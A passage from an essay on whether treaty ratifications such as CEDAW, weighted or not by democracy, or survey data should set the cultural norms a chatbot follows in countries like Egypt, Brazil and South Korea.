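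An elected government's ratification of a treaty doesn't necessarily mean that its voters agree with each article. South Korea is a democracy and a party to the treaty, but only one in five of its people rejected an idea contrary to Article 11.

Requiring survey support would change the key much more. Article 11 would count in Brazil and fail in Egypt and South Korea. In Ethiopia, IHSN records 609 people who disagreed that men should come first and 595 who agreed, so a margin of fourteen respondents would decide whether the norm applied to a country of well over 100 million. Any right not covered by a survey would fail by default, which would reward governments for keeping questions out of surveys. Minorities, who need rights most, would have no say wherever the majority is against them.

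Almost every treaty norm qualifies if either kind of backing is enough. If both are required, the norm of equal access to work does not qualify in South Korea, although no government there has tried to leave the treaty.

### Weighting ratifications by regime

Instead of excluding non-democratic governments, a researcher could count them for less. If *w* is the weight of a non-democratic government, the support for a treaty is:

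*(democracies that joined + w × non-democracies that joined) ÷ (all democracies + w × all non-democracies)*

V-Dem classes 87 countries as democracies and 92 as non-democracies. Of these, 84 democracies and 85 non-democracies have joined CEDAW. If every government counts equally, support is 169 ÷ 179, or 94%. If a non-democratic government counts for half, support is 126.5 ÷ 133, or 95%. If it counts for nothing, support is 84 ÷ 87, or 97%. The weighting barely changes the level of support because both groups joined at similar rates. It would matter for a treaty joined mostly by non-democracies.

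Weighting ratifications by democracy score assumes that the score measures how well a government represents its people on this particular treaty. It also requires choosing the date at which to score each government. Brazil and South Korea would count in full if scored on their current governments. But Brazil ratified in February 1984, under military rule, and South Korea ratified that December, under a president who had come to power through a coup. If countries were classified by their governments at ratification, all five in the example would be non-democratic, and a weight of zero would exclude them all.

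### Who disappears from the count?

If ratification by a non-democratic government had a weight of zero, around 5.9 billion people who live in states that are party to CEDAW would not be represented in the count. That seems an odd remedy for the complaint that their governments never consulted them, since the researcher would be leaving them out because they had no vote at home.

She could reply that Egyptians lose nothing, because the ratification she removed was their rulers' decision. She is right about the evidence of opinion, since the survey contradicted everything that Egypt's ratification suggested about Egyptians' views. But a treaty count includes only governments, so Egyptians had no formal place in it except through that ratification. Without it, the standard for a chatbot in Cairo comes from the governments of Brazil, Norway and other democracies, which Egyptians can't vote out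 any more than they can their own.

Counting only ratifications by democracies would also hurt the Egyptians who support the treaty. A woman in Cairo who wants to compete with men for a job can now say that her own state promised her the right to do so. Under the narrower count, the norm would survive, but she could say only that other countries had accepted it, and her opponents could more easily call it foreign.

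The researcher could keep Egypt's ratification as a record of what the state owes its people, give it no weight as evidence of what they think, and ask them directly. On this question, though, 90% of them disagreed with the treaty. If she discounted the government because it did not speak for Egyptians, she would have to decide whether to follow that majority.
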